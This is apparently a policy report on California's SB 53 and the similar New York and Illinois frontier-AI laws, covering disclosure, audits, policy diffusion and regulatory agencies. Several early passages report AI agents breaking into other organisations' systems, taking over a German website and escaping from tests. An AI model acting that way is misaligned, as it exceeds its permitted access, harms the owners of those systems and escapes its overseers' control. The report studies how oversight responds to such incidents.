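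Voluntary disclosure also leaves out whatever a company prefers not to mention. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Such omissions are the best argument for mandatory disclosure, but SB 53 did not cover this incident.

Mandatory disclosure can discourage companies from looking for problems. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A company that never reviewed its logs would have found none, and under SB 53 the 15-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers an incident. If California widened its definition of an incident to cover such cases, it would also need to require companies to keep and check their logs. Otherwise, companies that checked carefully would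 report more incidents and appear more dangerous than those that did not.

### What stays confidential

The Toxics Release Inventory and the mortgage data led to action because people outside government could use them. The investors Hamilton studied knew which companies were polluting, and Dedman could calculate how much mortgage lending each neighbourhood received. Under SB 53, the reports with the most new information go only to the state. The California Legislature kept three kinds of document out of public records: incident reports, assessments of the risk from internal use of models, and employees' reports of violations.

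The California Legislature also barred the Office of Emergency Services from including anything in its anonymised yearly summary that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are only a few large frontier developers, even a basic description of an incident could reveal which company was involved, so the office may have to make its summaries too vague for legislators to learn much from.

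Secrecy can be useful because a detailed report on how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and companies may be more candid if their mistakes will not be publicised. Since 1976, pilots have reported errors confidentially to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. That system works partly because its staff can analyse the reports and pass on warnings.

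Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need confidentiality, but object that some state laws also prevent agencies from sharing assessments of internal use with other governments. A report of surprising behaviour in an unreleased model may matter most to federal officials, but they can't use it if it stays with a state agency in Illinois.

### The evidence behind the new proposals

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. It describes these laws as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is supposed to help by having companies disclose how they manage risks and letting the government verify what they claim. Some of the guide's writers had led or written the working group's 2025 report, so the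 guide is a sympathetic account of the law.

Even so, it finds three large gaps. California needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI. Much of the evidence about recursive self-improvement would come from models that companies use internally, and the public cannot see what companies report about that use under SB 53.

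A week later, Newsom's administration released recommendations that would address all three. The state would set baseline standards to replace the companies' own, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and make companies report more kinds of incident, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

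Disclosure does seem to have led to these proposals, because the governor's office justified them partly by the incidents in which models escaped from tests. But the disclosures came from Hugging Face, which detected the break-in, and from the AI companies themselves. SB 53 did not require any of them, so the evidence came from voluntary reports rather than mandatory disclosure.

The law still provided a starting point for the response. Legislators could ask at a hearing why a reporting system had missed such an obvious case, and proposals could be amendments to an existing law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had fought the stricter bill in 2024, now wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* connects the request to the incidents that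 the law had missed. Political pressure after the hack may explain the request better than anything OpenAI learned from complying.

The first yearly summary of incident reports will better test whether SB 53 produces evidence for stronger rules. If it describes serious incidents that nobody outside the companies knew about, mandatory reporting will have revealed something that voluntary disclosure did not. If it describes none, legislators will not know whether the year was safe or the law's definition of an incident was too narrow.

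Disclosure could lead to stronger regulation even if the reports are uninformative. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, supports the law but warns that the reports it requires could become a formality from which the state learns little. It argues that legislators may then lose faith in transparency and turn to stricter regulation.

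## How state laws copy one another, upward and downward

New York and Illinois took much of the wording of their frontier AI laws from California's SB 53. Political scientists call this spread of policy between governments policy diffusion. A state that copies a law may improve or weaken it. It may also copy a mild law instead of passing a stricter one it was about to adopt, so diffusion can limit regulation as well as strengthen it over time.

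### Why governments copy

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguish four ways policies spread. In *learning*, a government adopts a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. In *competition*, it considers how its neighbours' rules will affect its own economy. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants, for example, if diners can drive to the next town. *Imitation* means copying another government because of its size or reputation, regardless of what the policy achieved there. In *coercion*, a more powerful government imposes a policy or penalises the alternatives.

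Shipan and Volden looked for these mechanisms in the antismoking rules of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of all four. The effect of imitation faded soonest. Larger cities relied on it less and were better at learning.

New York and Illinois could not have learned much from SB 53's results. In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York agreed to adopt most of its text. Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, before California had published a summary of incident reports. Both states could learn only about the politics, for example that California's governor would sign this bill after vetoing an earlier one on AI safety.

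In an earlier study (2006), Shipan and Volden examined whether city smoking laws led to state ones. City laws might build momentum for a state law, which they called a snowball effect, or satisfy the demand for one, which they called a pressure valve. They found the snowball effect in states with professional legislatures and strong health groups, and the pressure valve where these were weak. California, New York and Illinois all have full-time or nearly full-time legislatures, so this research would suggest a snowball effect there.

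### When one state's rule reaches the whole country

A state's rule can change what companies do elsewhere even if no other state copies it. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel called this the California effect, after California's car emissions standards. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market supported stricter European standards, which would cost them less than they would cost rivals that sold mostly small cars at home.

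The effect depends on three conditions. The state's market must be too large for companies to abandon, making a separate version of the product for that state must be expensive, and some companies must gain from uniform rules. California easily meets the first condition because it produces 14.5% of the country's economic output, according to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*.

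A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that frontier models meet the second condition better than most products do. Farmers can build separate pens for the pigs whose meat they sell in California, but training a second model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking. The commentary argues that this is dangerous because a vague or mistaken state rule would also affect people in other states, who cannot vote out the legislators who wrote it.

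That argument applies best to rules about how companies train models, and SB 53 has none. Most of its duties concern documents. Anyone can read a published framework, but a company can easily send a confidential report to one state and not another.

The audit that Illinois requires is hard to confine to one state, because developers don't train their models separately for Illinois. Illinois also requires each large developer to publish a summary of the audit on its website, so Californians will get some of the benefit of the audit requirement that Scott Wiener dropped from SB 53. This may make other states less likely to copy Illinois. Legislators in Michigan, for example, may see little point in requiring the same audit, since their law would mainly add a second attorney general who could act on the results.

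### Two Californian precedents

In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data. No other state had such a law in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. ChoicePoint at first notified only about 35,000 people, all in California. After protests from other states' attorneys general, it notified about 110,000 more people elsewhere. About twenty states passed notification laws that year, and in 2018 Alabama became the fiftieth state to have one.

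The scandal was the immediate cause, but California's law contributed. If the law had not required ChoicePoint to notify Californians, the company might have told nobody, and residents of other states would not have learned that they lacked the same right.

States that copied California's breach-notification law made some clauses weaker and others stronger. Many let a company stay silent if it judged that a breach was unlikely to cause harm, which California does not allow. But Florida set a 30-day deadline for notices in 2014, and California did not do the same until 2025. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that notification laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%, so the policy that spread had a modest benefit.

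Privacy laws spread differently. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets residents see the data that companies hold about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Legislators passed it in about a week to keep a stricter measure off the ballot. Companies caught unprepared in California worked harder to influence the laws in the next states. Virginia passed its own law in 2021, and Reuters reported later that year that Amazon had drafted the bill.

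Virginia's law defined the sale of data more narrowly than California's. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and companies had 30 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. Californians could sue over some data breaches, and a 2020 ballot measure created a state privacy agency. Virginia's law was stricter on a few points, such as requiring companies to get consent before using sensitive data.

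By the end of 2025 about 19 states had broad privacy laws, and nearly all except California's followed Virginia's structure. Utah and Iowa passed even weaker versions. In 2024 Maryland used the same structure for a much stricter law that bans the sale of sensitive data, so at least one state went further using a template that industry helped write.

The two precedents probably differ because companies could limit privacy rights to one state more easily than they could limit breach warnings. ChoicePoint could not easily defend warning only its Californian victims, whereas a website can offer privacy rights only to Californians without much embarrassment. On privacy, technology companies also had an alternative bill to offer legislators who wanted to pass a law. The second state's law may therefore matter more than the first's, because it determines which version later states copy.

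### New York replaces a stricter bill

New York was the second state to enact a frontier AI law, though its legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. As passed, the bill barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. It required reports on a wider range of incidents and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. According to CSIS, the bill's first version had also protected whistleblowers and required outside audits.

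Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026, and she signed it in March. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that the amendment copied most of SB 53's legislative findings and many of its definitions, including those of catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident.

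In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". It differs from Vogel's California effect because New York copied a California rule that was weaker than the one its own legislature had passed. New York still kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations than California, and it created an office that can add transparency requirements by regulation.

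Hochul gave no public explanation for the change. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably made it because California's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Federal pressure may also have contributed, since President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the bill. A leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version did not. A governor worried about lawsuits or lost funding could reasonably have concluded that copying California's text was safer than keeping the legislature's. Such pressure would be coercion in Shipan and Volden's sense, although the federal government had only made threats.

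The RAISE Act is the best evidence so far that a first frontier AI law can become an upper limit in another state. New York's legislature had passed stricter rules, but the final law replaced them with rules modeled on SB 53, California's milder law. Without SB 53, however, New York Governor Hochul might have vetoed the bill or negotiated a different compromise. There was precedent for a veto, since California Governor Newsom had vetoed a ban on risky releases in 2024. If a veto was the realistic alternative, SB 53 helped New York get a law it would otherwise have lacked.

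### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators could have copied California's SB 53 almost exactly. *HB4799*, sent to the House Rules Committee in February 2026, had the same title as the California act and proposed a public computing service, ILCompute, much like the CalCompute service planned in SB 53. A rival bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, included outside audits and rules for chatbots. SB 315, the bill that passed, combined California's structure with an audit.

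The Illinois bill moved quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on 11 May. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House followed 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the conditions. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls.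 Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Lawyers disagree about how much the auditor has to check. Latham & Watkins describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. On DLA Piper's reading, an auditor might not have to check whether a developer had reported all its incidents. On either reading, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that promises little can pass by keeping those promises.

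The audit provoked most of the opposition. Capitol News Illinois quotes one critic who said the audit broke a plan to have "three states all following the same framework" in the first year. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. He became a co-sponsor after amendments set out who was qualified. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, still objected that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

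Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed, as Zimmermann reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). This is some evidence against the prediction that compliant companies will resist duties none of them yet meets. It is weaker than it looks because the companies accepted an audit rather than campaigning for one, and they may have valued nearly uniform state laws more than they disliked the expense. The audit duty also starts 18 months after the signing, which leaves Congress time to preempt it.

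### The three laws compared

New York and Illinois adopted SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds, so the laws cover the same companies. Both states also adopted its 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents. The laws differ mainly in their other clauses.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
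| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year for large developers |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year, with fees |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

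No state is the strictest on every subject. California's law took effect first, and Wilson Sonsini notes that it lets covered employees sue over retaliation. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their frontier AI laws, while California's law has no comparable general bar. Like SB 53, SB 315 also limits local governments' power to make their own rules.

Two other states have similar bills. Michigan's HB 4668, introduced by the Republican Sarah Lightner, would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would cover developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for their models over a year, including more than $5 million on a single model. Massachusetts's S. 2630 is closer to SB 53, with the same revenue threshold, a 15-day reporting deadline and no compulsory audit. In June 2026 CSIS described both bills as at an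 early stage. Both legislatures' two-year terms end around the new year, so sponsors will have to reintroduce either bill if it has not passed by then.

### Do modest bills pass and stricter ones fail?

CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and concluded that the most demanding proposals failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The history of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act supports this, as does the absence of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, often called a "kill switch", from all the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

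The Illinois audit is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. In 2025, sponsors in both California and New York had to give up audits, among other strict provisions. A year later, no member of the Illinois House voted against them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes fierce lobbying against the Illinois bill by the technology industry, except Anthropic and OpenAI, so legislators were not simply writing into law what the whole industry already accepted.

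Calling the audit modest because it passed would make the rule impossible to disprove, so it is more useful to specify which duties the rule covers. No state has enacted a ban on releasing dangerous frontier models. Only one legislature has passed such a ban since SB 1047, and its governor removed it. CSIS is right so far about limits on what developers may build or release, but legislatures are now willing to go further than they were in 2025 in checking whether developers keep their promises.

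The sample is also small. Governors Newsom and Hochul were responsible for the two most important defeats of strict bills, each of which had passed the state legislature. The pattern may reflect the caution of governors in states with large technology or financial industries more than a general limit on what legislators will support.

### A higher minimum or a fixed template

The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If a developer follows the strictest rule on each subject, its minimum standard rises everywhere whenever one of the three similar state laws adds a requirement, and a fourth state with a weaker law could not lower it. Supporters of stronger regulation would then need to win in only one state at a time.

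A widely copied template can bring rules to more states while making it less likely that any state adopts a stronger one. Suppose ten states are each considering a frontier AI law, and each has an independent 10% chance of adding some new duty, such as tests by a government laboratory. The chance that at least one state adds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the wish to stay in line with other states reduces each state's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one adds the duty falls to about 18%.

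There is some evidence of this pressure to conform. New York gave up stricter provisions to match California, and the critic quoted in Illinois objected that the audit violated the principle of uniformity. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A company that wants uniform state laws has reason to support a third state that copies the existing law and to oppose a fourth that wants something different. But the pressure is not overwhelming, since Illinois departed from the template within months of New York's decision to follow it.

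Copying can also spread mistakes. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market R Street Institute, gives the example of a California rule requiring large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix the rule's privacy problems before it took effect, but by then the idea had reached New York, Florida and Virginia. The frontier AI laws have a similar problem, though the critics who raise it are on the other side of the regulation debate. All three laws contain California's definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the OpenAI hack. If New York had kept its broader definition, legislators could at least have compared the two.

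John Bailey, who wrote AEI's comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules for it. That pace is a reason to be wary of adding duties state by state. A compulsory test that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's, and several legislatures would then have to repeal it. The Illinois audit largely avoids this problem because the auditor checks whether a developer follows its current framework. Parts of transparency laws can also go out of date, such as a computing threshold or the definition of an incident.

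States have also begun to push one another toward stronger rules. Newsom's September order, which sought recommendations on mandatory independent verification, came two months after Pritzker signed Illinois's audit requirement. He may have learned from Illinois that such a requirement could win support from both parties and leading developers, although the OpenAI hack alone would have been reason enough to issue the order.

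A fourth state law may give better evidence than the third did of whether first laws lead to stronger regulation or become its upper limit. If Massachusetts passed S. 2630 as written, developers that already comply with the other three laws would have to change almost nothing. Michigan's bill, by contrast, would extend audits to some developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which Illinois's law does not cover.

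## What agencies created by a first law make possible

A state that copies SB 53's text still needs its own officials to carry out the law. Even a weak first law can add to state capacity, which is the staff, expertise, data and legal powers that a government uses to carry out policy.

Officials who regularly handle an industry's reports learn how the industry works and see dangerous conduct they have no power to stop. Doctors, journalists or consumer groups may come to rely on their judgement. When an accident makes legislators want to act, these officials can offer a list of gaps in the law and perhaps a draft bill.

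### How officials gain influence over their own powers

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed this argument in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of three federal departments between 1862 and 1928. He defines officials as autonomous when politicians and organised interests go along with what the officials want despite preferring something else.

Carpenter found that this requires officials with aims of their own, an agency that can do things nobody else can, and a reputation among many different groups for doing them well. A politician who attacks such an agency offends voters in both parties. The Post Office, for example, began delivering mail to farms as an experiment in 1896. Farmers came to depend on it, and Congress made the service permanent in 1902.

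Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) applies the argument to the FDA. The agency can keep a drug off the market, and its officials have also shaped what companies and doctors accept as evidence that a drug works. On this account, collecting reports does little for an agency unless people notice its staff doing something useful with them.

### From drug labels to proof that drugs work

The first national drug law gave new powers to an existing agency. Harvey Wiley had been chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture since 1883. His staff published analyses of adulterated food, and from 1902 he fed borax and other preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad. He also won the support of women's clubs, doctors and state food officials.

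Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, disgusted the public with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act that June. The Senate had approved its version in February, so the scandal mainly helped get the bill through the House. Wiley and his allies had spent years preparing the bill and building support for it.

The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act mostly regulated labels. Companies had to list alcohol, opium and certain other drugs, and could not lie about ingredients, but they did not have to test their products. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover false claims that a medicine cured a disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the government could prove an intent to defraud.

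Officials learned where this law failed by enforcing it. By 1933 the FDA, which had taken over enforcement, had collected products it could not remove from sale, including a useless diabetes remedy and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. The agency exhibited them in what became known as the Chamber of Horrors and helped draft a much stronger bill. Manufacturers opposed the bill, and it stalled for five years.

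In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent that it had not tested for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA had to seize the bottles for mislabelling. The company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, but it contained none.

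The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. They could sell the drug if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. The FDA had prepared most of the other provisions, such as control over cosmetics and medical devices, but its 1933 bill had not included safety review before sale. The deaths led Congress to add that review, the law's most important provision, and to pass the law, though it helped that officials could quickly explain what had gone wrong and propose a remedy.

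In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its safety data were inadequate, which stopped the drug from being approved by default. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because it was causing severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States, where the company had distributed it only for what it claimed was research.

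Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and opponents had badly weakened his bill by the summer of 1962. Then *The Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. In October, Congress required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it.

Thalidomide was an odd reason to require proof of effectiveness, because the drug worked as a sedative and the 1938 law had kept it off the American market. The near miss won the FDA public support, which helped Congress pass a requirement that reformers had already prepared. Carpenter shows that FDA reviewers had been considering effectiveness during the 1950s, since no risk is worth taking for a drug that does nothing. The 1962 law partly confirmed this practice.

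Britain, a rough comparison, had no agency that reviewed new drugs for safety when companies sold thalidomide there from 1958 to 1961. The government set up a review committee in 1963, and Parliament passed a full licensing law in 1968. A disaster can therefore lead to strong regulation even without an established agency. The United States began safety reviews 25 years before Britain did, but it had also had its own disaster in 1937, so the FDA does not account for all of the difference between the two countries.

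An agency's success in obtaining new powers doesn't mean that those powers do more good than harm. Some economists think the 1962 drug law was a mistake. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little improvement in their quality. Critics of this estimate say the number was already falling before the law and fell in other countries too.

### Agencies that defer to industry, shrink or close

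The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A captured agency may oppose stronger law or write rules that keep out new competitors. Capture can also result from a lack of expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers. Boeing's staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX, and the agency did not properly understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, after the crashes.

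An agency may also have too little money to learn much. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had nearly 1,000 employees in 1980 but only about 400 in 2007, when companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. A president can also appoint people who, unlike the officials Carpenter describes, don't want more authority. In autumn 2007, the commission's acting head, Nancy Nord, objected to several of the new powers in a Senate bill and asked the Senate to reject it, although it would also have increased the agency's budget and maximum penalties. Congress passed a strong law in 2008 anyway.

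Legislators can also close an agency. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and the office produced about 750 studies. Its reports were respected, but few people outside Congress depended on them. The office cost around $22 million a year. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they wanted to show that they could cut Congress's own spending. Congress stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995, but never repealed the law that created it.

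### Who oversees frontier AI

| Body | Main powers over frontier AI | Important power it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive reports and publish a yearly summary | Demand more information from a developer |
| California's attorney general | Sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation | Change by regulation which developers are covered |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Register large developers and add transparency duties by regulation | Block the release of a dangerous model |
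| Federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models by agreement and write voluntary guidance | Require a developer to submit a model |

California planned to carry out SB 53 with very few people. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's request for two positions and $618,000 a year at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which would have a total of 1,914 positions. The governor also requested three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open, so the final figures may differ.

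Two people could still handle the paperwork. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law's heavier duties apply to five to eight companies. If eight companies each sent a summary of internal risks every three months, the office would receive 32 summaries a year, plus any incident reports. Judging whether a summary is right would be harder, and SB 53 doesn't give the office power to run its own tests on a developer's models.

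Developers submit their reports through the office's cybersecurity hub, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Office of the Governor of California (2026) has expanded the hub's role in gathering intelligence on cyber threats. The hub's analysts should be able to understand a report about a model breaking into a computer system, but they may need outside help with one about biological weapons.

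California also has to compete with AI companies for experts. The Carnegie guide to SB 53 by Ziosi and others lists its contributors' later jobs. Michael Chen, a member of the writing group, had moved to Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, had gone to Anthropic, and an adviser to the guide had gone to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also make it harder for a state office to keep experienced staff for as long as Wiley stayed in Washington.

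The same budget requested eight positions for SB 53 at the attorney general's department, costing $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. The department would need to win more than two maximum fines a year to cover this, though the fines are not meant to recover costs. With four times as many positions as Cal OES, the department may learn more about developers than Cal OES does, particularly if it investigates a company or receives complaints from employees.

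Both bodies can pass incident reports to the California Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. At the August hearing, a Cal OES official explained that the OpenAI hack fell below the reporting threshold. This is the closest a California agency has come to finding a gap in its powers, but he was answering a legislator's question, and there is no sign yet that the office is campaigning for a wider law.

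New York's office is a better candidate for the kind of agency Carpenter described, because it can write rules. Its parent department regulates banks and insurers, has experienced examiners and funds most of its work by charging the companies it oversees. The department has tightened its rules before. In 2017 it required financial companies to maintain cybersecurity programmes and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and in 2023 it added independent audits for the largest companies and a 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether the department will do the same with its rules for AI developers.

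The attorneys general of New York and Illinois can also sue developers. From 2028, Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency will have access to audit reports. These should tell them more about developers' internal controls than California's officials can learn from company summaries.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation probably has more technical expertise than any of the state bodies, but its position is less secure. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Congress provided $10 million for its first full year. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and refocused it on standards, national security and American competitiveness. No statute established the centre, so a new administration could change its purpose without a vote in Congress.

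The June 2026 House draft would have given the centre a legal basis. Under the draft, the centre's staff would license auditors, receive their findings and refer violations for enforcement. Because the successor bill has not passed, the centre still depends largely on developers' cooperation, and a developer that disliked the centre's findings could be slower to cooperate next time.

### California's two auditor laws

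Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that he cited concerns raised by recent incidents. Both laws assign work to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department.

SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor of AI risk can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the dangers of an AI system, employ technical experts and stay independent of the companies they examine. A company may pay the organisation at market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to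 the legislature.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous year. They must describe what they could not examine and keep their records for ten years. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry.

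An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor can still hope to be hired soon after it ends.

Neither law requires AI developers to hire anyone. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of SB 813's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the bill's framework voluntary. Developers do have some incentive to use it, because courts can consider an audit as evidence in lawsuits over harm caused by AI. Earlier versions of the bill would have given them a much stronger incentive by making certification a defence or, in a later draft, grounds for presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care.

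California came close to creating a specialised AI agency. *SB 813* (2026), a July staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill with a seven-member commission that would have written safety standards and reviewed them every year. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for every industry that uses AI. The final law does not create a commission or require anyone to write standards. The chamber's objection was reasonable, but a better-staffed commission would also have addressed it and given California a body with a lasting interest in AI safety.

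### Whether California could require audits without these laws

California could legally have required audits before it passed either law. Illinois set auditors' qualifications in the same act that required the audits. Under the draft of SB 53 that included audits, the results would have gone to the attorney general, and the audits did not depend on a registry. On 10 September, one day after signing the auditor laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, as Tobey and colleagues report. By its own terms, AB 1405 also does not delay audits required by laws that take effect before it.

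The larger obstacle was political. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, several earlier state bills, including two on chatbots and one on health care, had lost their audit requirements. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed procedures or rules of professional conduct. The committee's staff concluded that these gaps, more than a lack of interest in audits, had prevented a mandate. The two laws begin to fill them, which makes the laws a good example of removing one barrier before trying to pass a stronger rule.

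The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that had raised the problem, opposed both bills because it thought California would create its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the bills.

The laws will not by themselves ensure that audits are good. An auditor can join the registry by describing its methods and credentials, without passing an examination. Only the verification organisations have to demonstrate expertise. AB 1405 also requires auditors to give their reports to the company they audited, not to the state. A law mandating audits would therefore also need to require auditors to send their findings to officials, and the state would need staff who could understand them.

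Another gap is independent funding, because auditors, like evaluators, may depend on developers for their income. Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared fund. AB 1405's registration fees cover only the cost of running the registry, and the agency can spend them only if the legislature appropriates them.

Other states have taken even smaller steps. Virginia ordered only a study of whether to create an AI auditing framework, according to the bill summary published by PRIA, a policy-tracking service, though WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts it among the states that have one.

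Opponents could also use California's timetable to argue for delay. Legislators who want compulsory audits of frontier developers in 2027 will hear that the state has not yet decided who is qualified, and that the registry does not open until 2029. Illinois plans to start its audits in 2028. If they go reasonably well, California will have little reason to wait for its own registry.

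## Laws written to tighten over time

Illinois's audits of AI developers will begin in January 2028 without another vote, because legislators wrote the date into the law. This provision is an escalation mechanism, which tightens a law, or forces a decision on tightening it, at a set time or event. Supporters of a modest first law can use one to settle the next step while they still have a majority.

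### Who has to act

| Mechanism | Who must act for the rule to tighten | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled steps | Nobody, because the law already contains the dates and limits | The rule tightens |
| Automatic trigger | Whoever measures the triggering event, such as a company's revenue passing a threshold | The rule tightens when the event occurs, though a missing measurement can delay it |
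| Mandatory review | An agency has to study the rule, and then the agency or the legislature has to change it | The rule stays the same |
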